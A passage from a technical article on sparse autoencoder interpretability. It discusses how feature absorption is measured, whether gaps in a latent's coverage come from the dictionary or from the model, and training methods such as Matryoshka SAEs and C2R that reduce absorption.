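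The new score is clearly better for the second and third tokens but misleading for the last. Suppose that other latents contribute −1.0 in total, so that all contributions add up to 6.5, the projection of the model's activation. The main latents contribute 6 of this, and the rest comes from small overlaps that mostly cancel. The score includes the positive overlaps but not the negative ones, so it comes out at 20% absorption where a person would see none.

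Such overlaps probably don't explain the trend with L0. A higher L0 means more active latents and more chance overlaps, which should raise the score, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. The overlaps may still inflate individual scores. Raising the similarity threshold would remove many of them, but could also remove absorbing latents that are only weakly similar to the probe.

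An average of fractions is also hard to translate into missed cases. A score of 0.10 could mean that the main latents supply 90% of the first-letter direction on every token, and so may never miss one, or that they supply all of it on 90% of tokens and don't activate on the rest. A labeller choosing between dictionaries can start with the score but also needs recall.

The new score's biggest drawback is that it drops the causal evidence. A latent can contribute along the probe direction without affecting the model's answer, and the score would still count it. But the score no longer requires the model to produce a one-token answer, and it takes less compute. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 26 minutes per dictionary of 16,000 latents on a single consumer graphics card, after a reusable 33-minute setup.

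### Absorption after layer 17

Because the new score works in every layer, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, could measure the layers that the ablation test had left out. They studied pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to make the model cheaper to run, and used existing SAEs throughout. Before pruning, the average absorption scores were as follows:

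| Model | Layers | Average absorption score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 to 8 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9 to 17 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 to 25 | 0.121 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All evaluated layers | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B | Three layers | 0.429 |

By this score, absorption in Gemma 2 2B continues past layer 17 and is nearly twice as high there as in earlier layers. Chanin and colleagues had expected it to continue but could not confirm this with ablations. These scores are not evidence that the model still uses the absorbed information at the original token, because by then it has already copied the first letter elsewhere.

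The figure for Mistral is more than four times that for Gemma 2 9B, but this doesn't necessarily mean Mistral is more prone to absorption. Mistral's SAEs come from a different collection, and Gupte and colleagues had them for only three layers, so they warn against comparing the size of Mistral's results with the others.

Gemma's low scores also limit how much chance overlaps can contribute. In layers 0 to 17, they can add at most 0.067 to the score on average, even if none of the measured absorption is real. That is much less than the invented token's score of 0.20, but enough to matter when two dictionaries differ by only a few hundredths.

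The absorption score can also improve while an SAE's reconstruction gets worse. When Gupte and colleagues set the smallest half of Gemma 2 2B's weights to zero, the share of activation variance that the SAEs could reconstruct fell from 0.88 to 0.79, but the average absorption score improved slightly, from 0.084 to 0.080.

### Whether the probe finds the model's own concept

Every version of the test depends on a probe trained on labels. A probe can find any pattern in the activations that predicts the first letter, including one the model never uses. Shi and colleagues make the general point that successful probing shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. If the model didn't use the probe direction, a latent's mismatch with that direction wouldn't count as a failure.

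For "short", the ablations resolve most of this objection. The measure $m$ comes from the model's output and doesn't involve the probe. Removing the probe direction from latent 1085 made the latent's effect disappear, which wouldn't have happened if the model didn't use that direction.

In the toy model, the activations alone couldn't show that the parent was a separate feature. The ablations here add evidence about how later layers use the activation. To produce the first letter of "short", those layers rely on the latent's component along a direction that the probe learned from S-words in general, and the rest of the latent hardly matters. So it is reasonable to treat "starts with S" as something the model represents separately from the word, at least when a prompt asks for the first letter. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this component when "short" appears in an ordinary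 sentence.

The evidence behind the absorption rate is weaker than the evidence for this one case, because the routine metric doesn't repeat each latent's ablation with the probe direction removed. It might therefore count a latent whose ablation hurts spelling only because the model no longer recognises the word, if that latent passes the weak similarity filter. Such errors are probably uncommon, since most absorbing latents had similarities well above chance. But they would raise the rate, so it isn't guaranteed to be a lower limit. A labeller who cares about a particular latent can repeat the ablation with the probe direction removed, which takes little extra work.

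The objection applies most strongly to the *SAEBench* score, which doesn't use the model's output to correct for an imperfect probe. Suppose the training tokens include "Short" and "SHORT", and the test tokens include "short" with a leading space. The probe might learn a little of the direction for the word itself, because that direction predicts the letter S in training. A latent for "short" would then contribute along the probe direction even if it had absorbed nothing. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the train/test split would prevent this.

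Probe errors can also hide absorption, because neither version counts tokens that the probe misclassifies. The model may still represent the first letters of these tokens, and a specific latent may have absorbed the first-letter feature.

### Other concepts and newer models

The explanation of absorption applies to any hierarchy, and Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of "pig" and "mammal", "red" and "colour", and "India" and "Asia". But their score covers only first letters, as do the measurements by Chanin and colleagues and by Gupte and colleagues, and all three works used models from 2024 or earlier. An absorption rate for first letters in Gemma 2 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a latent for "mammal" or "harmful request" misses cases, particularly in a newer model. First letters are unusual because almost every example is a word that might have its own latent. Absorption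 may cause fewer misses for a concept with fewer common subtypes.

Small models are also a problem for this test. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M than in Gemma 2 2B, and suspect that the smaller model represents spelling and similar concepts only weakly. Gupte and colleagues got no valid absorption score for Pythia-70m because it had too few detectable first-letter features. They mention a warning in the *SAEBench* software that the test is reliable only for models with at least two billion parameters. Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B are smaller than that, so the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in them deserves less weight than the results for Gemma.

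The same test would work for some other concepts. For "mammal", a researcher could take a list of animals from a reference work, train a probe on their names, and find the main latents with a k-sparse probe. The projection onto the probe would show whether latents for particular animals, such as pigs, supply the direction that the main latents leave out. A prompt asking for each animal's class would also allow ablations, if the model can answer in one token and usually answers correctly. For deception, people disagree about the labels and no single token gives the answer, so even the version without ablation would need carefully annotated examples.

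The SAE's weights may help detect absorption even without labels. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for the mismatch between encoder and decoder that absorption produced in their toy models. With the weights from their proof, the encoder directions of the main latent and the child's latent have a dot product of $-\delta$, while their decoder directions have a dot product of $+\delta$. Without absorption, both dot products are zero. A labeller could therefore search for latents whose decoder directions overlap positively with the main latent's while their encoder directions overlap negatively. Chanin and colleagues caution that such a mismatch can have other causes, so the search would produce candidates for testing, such as words to add to the list of inputs on which the labeller checks recall.

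## Deciding whether a gap lies in the dictionary or in the model

When a latent misses cases that its label covers, the SAE may have divided one of the model's concepts among several latents, or the model may not have a concept that matches the label. Suppose someone labels a latent "mammal" and finds that it misses whales and bats. If the model represents all mammals along one direction, another dictionary could have a latent that covers them. If the model only groups furry animals with four legs, no dictionary will have a latent for mammals, and the label should be changed.

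If we attribute every gap to the dictionary, we assume that a large enough catalogue of nameable features would describe the model completely. Smith (2024) sets out this assumption and doubts it in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

### Testing the missed case itself

A linear probe can show whether the activation for "short" contains the first letter. The probe's training set must exclude "short", "Short" and the other missed words, or the probe may learn them one by one. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any division of 2,000 tokens into two groups, even a random one, so success on the training tokens means little. But if a probe trained on words such as "sun" and "seven" also detects "short", it has found a direction that these words share.

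Running the same probe on the SAE's reconstruction takes almost no extra work. If the probe succeeds on the original activation but fails on the reconstruction, the dictionary has lost the first-letter information. If it succeeds on both, other latents are carrying that information.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of the scale. Ablating the latent for "short" supports a stronger claim, because the model's answer depended on the component along the first-letter direction.

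| Probe on the missed case | Removing the concept's direction from the specific latent | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Changes the model's answer | The dictionary moved part of the concept to the specific latent |
| Succeeds | Changes nothing | The concept is readable, but this prompt gives no evidence that the model uses it |
| Succeeds, but fails on the reconstruction | No latent to test | The dictionary left the concept out |
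| Fails | No direction to remove | The model may not hold the concept as the label draws it |

A failed probe or ablation is weaker evidence than a successful one. A probe can fail because it had too few training examples, or because no linear boundary separates the concept from everything else. An ablation can have no effect because the prompt doesn't require the concept, or because the model has already copied the information to another token.

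### Repeating the test in other dictionaries

If a second dictionary for the same layer has a latent that fires on both "sun" and "short", the gap comes from the original dictionary rather than the model. Chanin and colleagues found that the letters most affected by absorption varied widely between Gemma Scope dictionaries, as we would expect if most of these gaps came from the dictionaries.

A gap that appears in every dictionary is harder to interpret. In the toy proof, absorption lowers the training loss with only two features, which are at right angles and exist separately by construction. Absorption is therefore better evidence about the training objective than about the model. Training dictionaries with similar objectives on similar text favors giving a common word such as "short" its own latent and letting that latent absorb the first letter, so finding the same gap in ten of them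 is much weaker evidence of a gap in the model than ten independent observations would be.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different sets of latents when they differ only in the seed, the number that determines their random initial weights. A latent with no counterpart under another seed may still predict something useful, but it is poor evidence that the model contains exactly that unit. The same is true of an exception that appears under only one seed.

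To compare dictionaries, a labeller first has to find the main latent's counterpart in the other dictionary. Similar decoder directions are a good guide because absorption changes the main latent's encoder but not its decoder. This also means that two latents with identical decoder directions may not fire on the same inputs. In the toy model, a main latent with 80% recall and one with 100% recall have the same decoder direction, so the labeller also has to run the missed cases through both latents.

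### Stitching dictionaries together

A wider dictionary may have a latent for a case that a narrower one misses, either because it captures information the narrower one lacks or because it divides the same information more finely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE stitching, a method for distinguishing these two possibilities.

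An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so one can add latents from another SAE to the sum:

$$\hat a = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,d_i + \sum_{j \in T} f'_j\,d'_j.$$

$S$ is the set of latents from the narrower dictionary and $T$ is the set from the wider one. Each $f$ is an activation and each $d$ is a decoder direction. The offset $b$ is an average of the two dictionaries' offsets, weighted by the number of latents from each. If adding a latent from the wider dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, it adds new information, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the combined dictionary represents something twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and it should replace similar latents from the narrower dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

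Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues instead sort latents by the highest cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrower dictionary. They count a latent as novel if this similarity is below a threshold. They chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B by inspecting the data.

They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest relatives in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary does particularly badly where this latent fires:

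| Dictionary | Error where the "make sure" latent is silent | Error where it fires | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 latents | 2.70 | 3.29 | 0.59 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.23 | 2.52 | 0.29 |

Leask and colleagues then gradually turned each dictionary into the next larger one, going from 768 latents to 12,288. They first added the novel latents, which raised L0. Then they swapped groups of related latents, which lowered L0 on average because the wider dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average, so the narrower dictionaries were incomplete as well as coarse.

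Absorbing latents fit the two categories less neatly. We can add the toy model's absorbing latent, whose decoder direction is $\phi_1 + \phi_2$, to a narrow dictionary with a single latent for the parent $\phi_1$. When parent and child occur together, the narrow dictionary alone reconstructs $\phi_1$ and misses $\phi_2$, for a squared error of 1. After the addition, it reconstructs $2\phi_1 + \phi_2$, and the error is still 1 because the new latent supplies the missing child but duplicates the parent. The new latent's similarity to $\phi_1$ is 0.71, barely above the GPT-2 threshold, so the shortcut would classify it as a reconstruction latent.

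The absorbing latent for "short" in Gemma had a similarity of 0.12 to the first-letter probe. It would count as novel when compared with a latent for S, even though it also carries the first letter. A labeller can use stitching to learn whether a narrower dictionary lacked information about "short", but still needs the projection onto the probe to find absorption.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some latents in the wider dictionaries resembled several latents in the narrower one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. It can also use nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Pressure towards sparsity favours the nine, although they add no information. If all three shapes are equally common, a "blue square" latent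 labelled "blue" will have a recall of one third.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE receives each direction as if it were an activation and rebuilds it from a few meta-latents. Its training data were the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active on each direction. A language model described them from the latents on which they were active:

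| Latent | Some of its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The first-letter entries matter for absorption because absorption produces latents for specific names or words that also encode the first letter. The decomposition doesn't show whether a general latent for capital E stays inactive on "Einstein", so it only provides a case to test.

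GPT-4o-mini received the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the latent's own description from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options came from random latents, so matching the general topic was often enough. Leask and colleagues also replaced the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the most similar directions from an ordinary SAE of comparable size, then retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE reconstructed only slightly worse, so the parts of a wide dictionary's latents look much like the latents of a narrow dictionary.

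The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Much of what distinguishes Einstein from another famous German scientist may be in the unexplained variance. The decomposition fits two possibilities: the model could represent Einstein purely as a combination of attributes, or it could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction is close to those of related concepts. A meta-SAE is also an SAE trained for sparsity, so there is no particular reason to think its parts are the smallest ones.

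### No width is the right one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides further). They conclude that no single dictionary width gives such a set. Narrow dictionaries leave information out, and wide ones contain latents that divide further. An even wider dictionary captures some of the missing information but can add more of these composite latents.

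The evidence counts against the hope that enlarging a standard SAE will eventually produce the model's true list of features, but it covers two language models and no dictionary as large as those in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It doesn't prove that no such list exists, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one does.

One reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being canonical. Someone studying how a model handles colours wants a feature for "blue", while someone tracing a single answer may want one for "blue square". Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing by the task, though their methods don't determine which width a task needs. Bricken and colleagues' view of a narrow dictionary as a summary also supports this reply.

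This reply works well for splitting, where a labeller can choose the level of detail, but badly for absorption, because hardly any task needs the label "starts with S, except *short*".

### Features that no single latent can hold

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. The interpretability company Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* gives as examples days of the week and months, which models arrange in loops, and years in history, which lie along smooth curves. Leask and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 in which a cluster of latents together reconstructed the days of the week as a cycle.

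Michaud and colleagues (2025) study how an SAE can cover one such curved feature with many latents. A circle of radius 1 shows the arithmetic. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can rebuild every point on it exactly, but most points need two of them at once. If only one latent may fire at a time, each has to cover an arc. A point at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest latent's direction then leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the largest such angle is $\pi/n$:

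| Latents around the circle | Largest squared error with one latent active |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 0.01 |

Adding latents always helps a little, and there is no correct number of them. A wider dictionary can keep cutting the curve into shorter arcs without finding anything new. If the curve represents years, a labeller might find a latent that fires on 1900 to 1930 and call it "years". Under that label, the latent would miss all the other years, which neighbouring latents would cover.

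Here the dictionary splits what the model represents as a single feature across several latents. No ordinary SAE could capture this feature with one latent, because each latent has only one decoder direction. The label should therefore apply to the group of latents, and searching for a dictionary with a single perfect "years" latent would be a waste of time.

A linear probe can also miss a curved feature. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle and all other words lie at its centre, no straight line separates the circle from the centre, so a linear probe for "day of the week" fails even though the model represents the days in order. Plotting the activations of the seven words in the plane where they differ most would reveal the circle. This plot is worth making for any concept with an order or a cycle before concluding that the model lacks it.

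### Whether the model's own neurons are better units

If dictionaries don't give canonical units, perhaps the model's own neurons do. Cammarata argued for this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata works at Goodfire and had earlier helped establish the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The neurons here are the hidden units of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two poles separately.

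In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons. The sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way, so the estimate depends much more on how one defines "one main meaning".

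Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as proof that neurons mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes suppress it. Anyone who had labelled the neuron "cars" would have found that it missed cars without a clear V shape. Those misses would have occurred because the label grouped images differently from the model, and not because of a faulty dictionary, since no dictionary was involved.

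Some of the supporting evidence comes from outside Goodfire. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs, so this doesn't show that each neuron has a single function. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

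Sparsity is less settled than these results suggest. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the companion's sparsity figures all come from one model, in which keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to limit the loss to the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so someone explaining a single token would have more neurons to read in the larger model.

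The critics mostly dispute how much follows from Cammarata's work. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays two more objections from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, calls the work solid but denies that the rise in interpretability from 1.7% to 90% is a like-for-like comparison, since the two figures come from different models and methods.

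For a labeller, the main limitation is that "one main job" is a claim about precision, so it describes only what a neuron fires on. A neuron could fire only on S-words and still miss half of them without changing the 90%. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda makes the related point that making sense of some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture.

If Cammarata is right, dictionaries would still lose some of their purpose. He describes an SAE as a second model that people study in place of the original. Labelling a neuron avoids the second model, so an SAE's sparsity penalty could no longer cause a missed case, but the way the original model divides its concepts still could. Cammarata finds that small networks have coarse neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while large networks have separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles splitting but happens in the model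 itself. He also suspects that "deception" is only a useful starting point and that the model builds deceptive behaviour from finer parts. If so, a latent labelled "deception" would miss cases in any dictionary.

His claim also doesn't cover every part of a model where people use dictionaries. The first-letter tests used the residual stream, where contributions from many neurons are added together, and the sum may not be readable even if the individual neurons are. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream, the MLP layers and attention, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. For now, the neuron results are a good reason to check whether a neuron tracks a concept before training a dictionary for it, but not to discard a latent that has passed a recall test.

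### A short decision procedure

Once a labeller has found missed cases, the following steps help to locate the gap:

1. Check that the model can use the concept on these inputs, for example by asking for the first letter of "short". If it usually answers wrongly, the model may not have learned the concept there.
2. Train a linear probe without the missed cases or their variants, then test it on them. If it fails, look for a curve or a cycle. If there is none and the model also answered wrongly, narrow the label.
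3. If the probe succeeds, run it on the SAE's reconstruction. If it fails there, the dictionary has lost the information, and a wider dictionary or a higher L0 may recover it.
4. If it succeeds on the reconstruction too, find the latents that supply the probe's direction. Ablate the largest contributor with and without that direction. If the effect on the answer depends on the direction, the gap lies in the dictionary.
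5. Find the main latent's closest counterparts in dictionaries with another width, L0 or seed, and run the missed cases through them. If one fires reliably, use it, after testing its recall on new inputs.
6. If every dictionary has the gap and the ablation shows nothing, record the cause as unknown. The probe may still work as a detector, but neither its success nor the latent's silence shows how the model divides the concept.

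## Training dictionaries that absorb less

When a gap comes from the dictionary itself, a labeller can look for another dictionary whose training rewards absorption less. Absorption requires a main latent whose encoder can keep it off for particular inputs, a more specific latent that supplies the missing direction, and a loss that counts only the final reconstruction. Researchers have tried to prevent each of these conditions.

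### Tied encoder and decoder weights

The simplest remedy is to make each latent use the same direction for encoding and decoding. In the toy model with one parent and one child, full absorption would then require the directions $(\phi_1-\phi_2)/\sqrt2$ for the main latent and $(\phi_1+\phi_2)/\sqrt2$ for the child's latent. Reconstruction would still be perfect, but the child's latent would also respond to the parent, because its encoder would contain the parent's direction. When the parent occurs alone, both latents would fire at 0.71. Full absorption would therefore raise the average L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.35, whereas it lowered the penalty to 0.27 when the encoder and decoder directions could differ.

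An SAE with tied weights recovers every feature in this toy model. It also recovers them when ten features share nine dimensions, but its reconstruction error then no longer reaches zero. Features that share dimensions overlap, and an untied encoder can tilt a latent's encoder direction away from the other features so that they don't activate it. A tied encoder can't do this without also changing what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

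These results are on artificial data, and tying the weights doesn't prevent absorption in every design. Suppose a TopK SAE with tied weights keeps one latent per token, and its two latents have the directions $\phi_1$ (the parent) and $(\phi_1+\phi_2)/\sqrt2$ (the parent plus the child). When the parent occurs alone, the latents have values of 1 and 0.71, so the SAE keeps the first. When the child is also present, the values are 1 and 1.41, so it keeps the second. The reconstruction is exact both times, but the first latent is off whenever the child is present. Tied weights don't prevent this because the absorption comes from competition between the latents.

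### Matryoshka SAEs

A standard SAE reconstructs each activation once, with all its latents available. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to do so several times with dictionaries of increasing size. Its latents have a fixed order. The first 2,048, for example, must reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the rest, then the first 6,144 must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the loss as

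$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m \in M}\Bigl\lVert a - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}.$$

$M$ is the list of dictionary sizes, $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and decoder direction of latent $i$, and $b$ is an offset. The last term can let latents that have stopped firing become useful again. A latent has the same activation in every reconstruction that includes it.

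Suppose the toy model's main latent forms an inner dictionary, and the child's latent belongs only to the full two-latent dictionary. When both features are present and the degree of absorption is $\delta$, the inner dictionary outputs $(1-\delta)\phi_1$. It misses $\delta\phi_1$ and all of $\phi_2$, so its squared error is $1+\delta^2$. The full dictionary still reconstructs the input perfectly, but the child's latent can't reduce the inner dictionary's error. Full absorption therefore doubles the inner dictionary's error from 1 to 2 on every input with the child.

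With an L1 penalty, a little absorption would still lower the total loss. It reduces the penalty by $\lambda\delta$ on each of these inputs and increases the inner error by $\delta^2$, so the total is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. Nesting limits absorption in this case but doesn't rule it out.

The order of the latents also matters. If the parent's and child's latents are in the same group, they always appear in the same reconstructions, so nesting adds no penalty for absorption. If the child's latent comes in an earlier group than the parent's, nesting encourages absorption, because the child's latent has to supply the parent's direction on its own. A parent is always at least as common as its child, so its latent should usually come earlier, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

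The first tests used artificial data. On the tree of features where a standard SAE's parent latents stopped firing for their children, a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only small overlaps. The next tests used a small language model trained on simple children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still fired on both.

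The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with five nested sizes in the Matryoshka SAE. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The last of the five groups contains 34,816 latents, more than half the dictionary. The grouping does not prevent children in this group from absorbing parents that are also in it, which may explain some of the remaining absorption.

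The Matryoshka SAE also did better on two tests that did not depend on first letters. On 35 classification tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news, a classifier limited to the single best latent did better with the Matryoshka SAE than with BatchTopK at every L0. In the other test, the researchers trained a classifier on data where profession and gender were correlated, then ablated the latents for gender. The classifier became better at telling professions apart with the Matryoshka SAE than with any of the six other designs. Neither test measures recall, but both suggest that nesting helps single latents represent concepts other than spelling.

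### What nesting costs

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less well than BatchTopK, leaving 30% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 40, compared with 28%. When the researchers passed the reconstructions back into Gemma, the model's predictions were about equally good with either SAE at larger L0 values. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

A less visible cost is that the inner dictionaries are narrow, and narrow dictionaries hedge. In the earlier toy example, a dictionary with one latent had its lowest error when the latent's direction tilted about 13 degrees from the parent towards the child. Now suppose that this latent is the inner dictionary and a second latent joins it in the full one. The second latent can correct the reconstruction when the child is present. When the parent occurs alone, it would have to subtract something, which it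 can't do because activations are never negative. The error on those inputs therefore counts twice, and the total is

$$0.40\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1-\sin2\theta).$$

The error in the latent's direction is smallest at about 7 degrees, where the child's component is 0.12 times the parent's. The full dictionary halves the hedging but doesn't remove it. The innermost dictionary in the Gemma experiment had 2,048 latents, well within the range where standard dictionaries for the same layer hedged severely. A general latent from a Matryoshka SAE may therefore have good recall but a slightly wrong direction, which matters more for changing the model's behaviour than for detecting a concept.

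Nesting can also hurt where a standard SAE works well. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 24 features, 16 of which had one or two parents. A standard SAE found all 24 and explained all the variance, while a Matryoshka SAE found 19 and explained 92%. Hedging could explain the five missing features, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. On models that play chess and Othello, where the true features of the board are known, the Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs and somewhat worse at high L0.

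Whoever trains the SAE can adjust the balance. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports several variations on Gemma:

- Giving the small dictionaries less weight in the loss brought the model's predictions back to the BatchTopK level but increased absorption.
- Three nested dictionaries preserved the model's predictions better than five, but had more absorption.
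- Ten reduced absorption slightly further, but the model's predictions and the interpretability scores got clearly worse.

### Penalising latents with similar directions

In the toy model, absorption made the two latents' decoder directions similar. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) therefore penalizes similar decoder directions. Avoiding the penalty requires removing the parent's direction from the child's latent, so the main latent must fire to supply it. The penalty also pushes apart latents for features whose directions really are similar.

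Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, combine this idea with a penalty on activations across a whole batch of tokens. Their added term is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{C2R}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i^2\,\bigl(\lVert z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\bigr).$$

The latent $j(i)$ is the one whose decoder direction is most similar to latent $i$'s, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, or zero if that is negative. The vector $z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over the batch, and $\lVert z_i\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

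Unlike an L1 penalty, this term can make absorption more expensive. In a batch of 1,000 inputs from the toy model, the parent occurs alone on 200 and with the child on 50. With unit-length decoders, the costs are:

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (L1) | 300 | 271 |
| $\lVert z_1\rVert_2 + \lVert z_2\rVert_2$ | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| $\rho^2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\rho^2$ times the sum of norms | 0 | 12.1 |

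The norms rise only modestly, and they don't discourage the first steps towards absorption. They start to rise only when the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent supplies exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}},$$

where $A$ is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the sum of the child's squared strengths. In the toy batch, $A/B$ is 4 and the share is a third. Jin and colleagues found a median ratio of about 82 among absorbing pairs in their trained SAEs, which lowers the share to about 10%. They report that 88% of the pairs were past this point, so their theoretical guarantee against absorption covers most pairs but not all. It also considers only two latents at a time.

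Much of the effect in the toy model comes from the factor $\rho^2$, but real absorbing latents may be harder to detect. The latent that absorbed "starts with S" for the word "short" had a similarity of 0.12 to the first-letter direction. If its similarity to the main latent is about the same, $\rho^2$ is 0.014, about 1/35 of the toy value. Its nearest neighbour may also be a latent for another word of similar meaning rather than the main latent.

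Jin and colleagues nevertheless measured large reductions in absorption. They trained four designs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, using Batch­TopK as the basis for all of them:

| Model and training data | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, average of five runs | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| The same layer, twice as much text | 0.215 | 0.024 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
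| The same layer, more varied text | 0.192 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

In discussing its five runs, the C2R paper says that C2R consistently has the lowest absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE's score is clearly lower, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Elsewhere the paper acknowledges this and argues that C2R offers a better balance because it preserves reconstruction. The difference in reconstruction is real but small. One measure compares the model's output when the activation is reconstructed with its output when the activation is deleted, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. C2R scored 0.963, BatchTopK 0.962 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.960. In layer 20 of Gemma, C2R and the Matryoshka SAE both scored 0.973.

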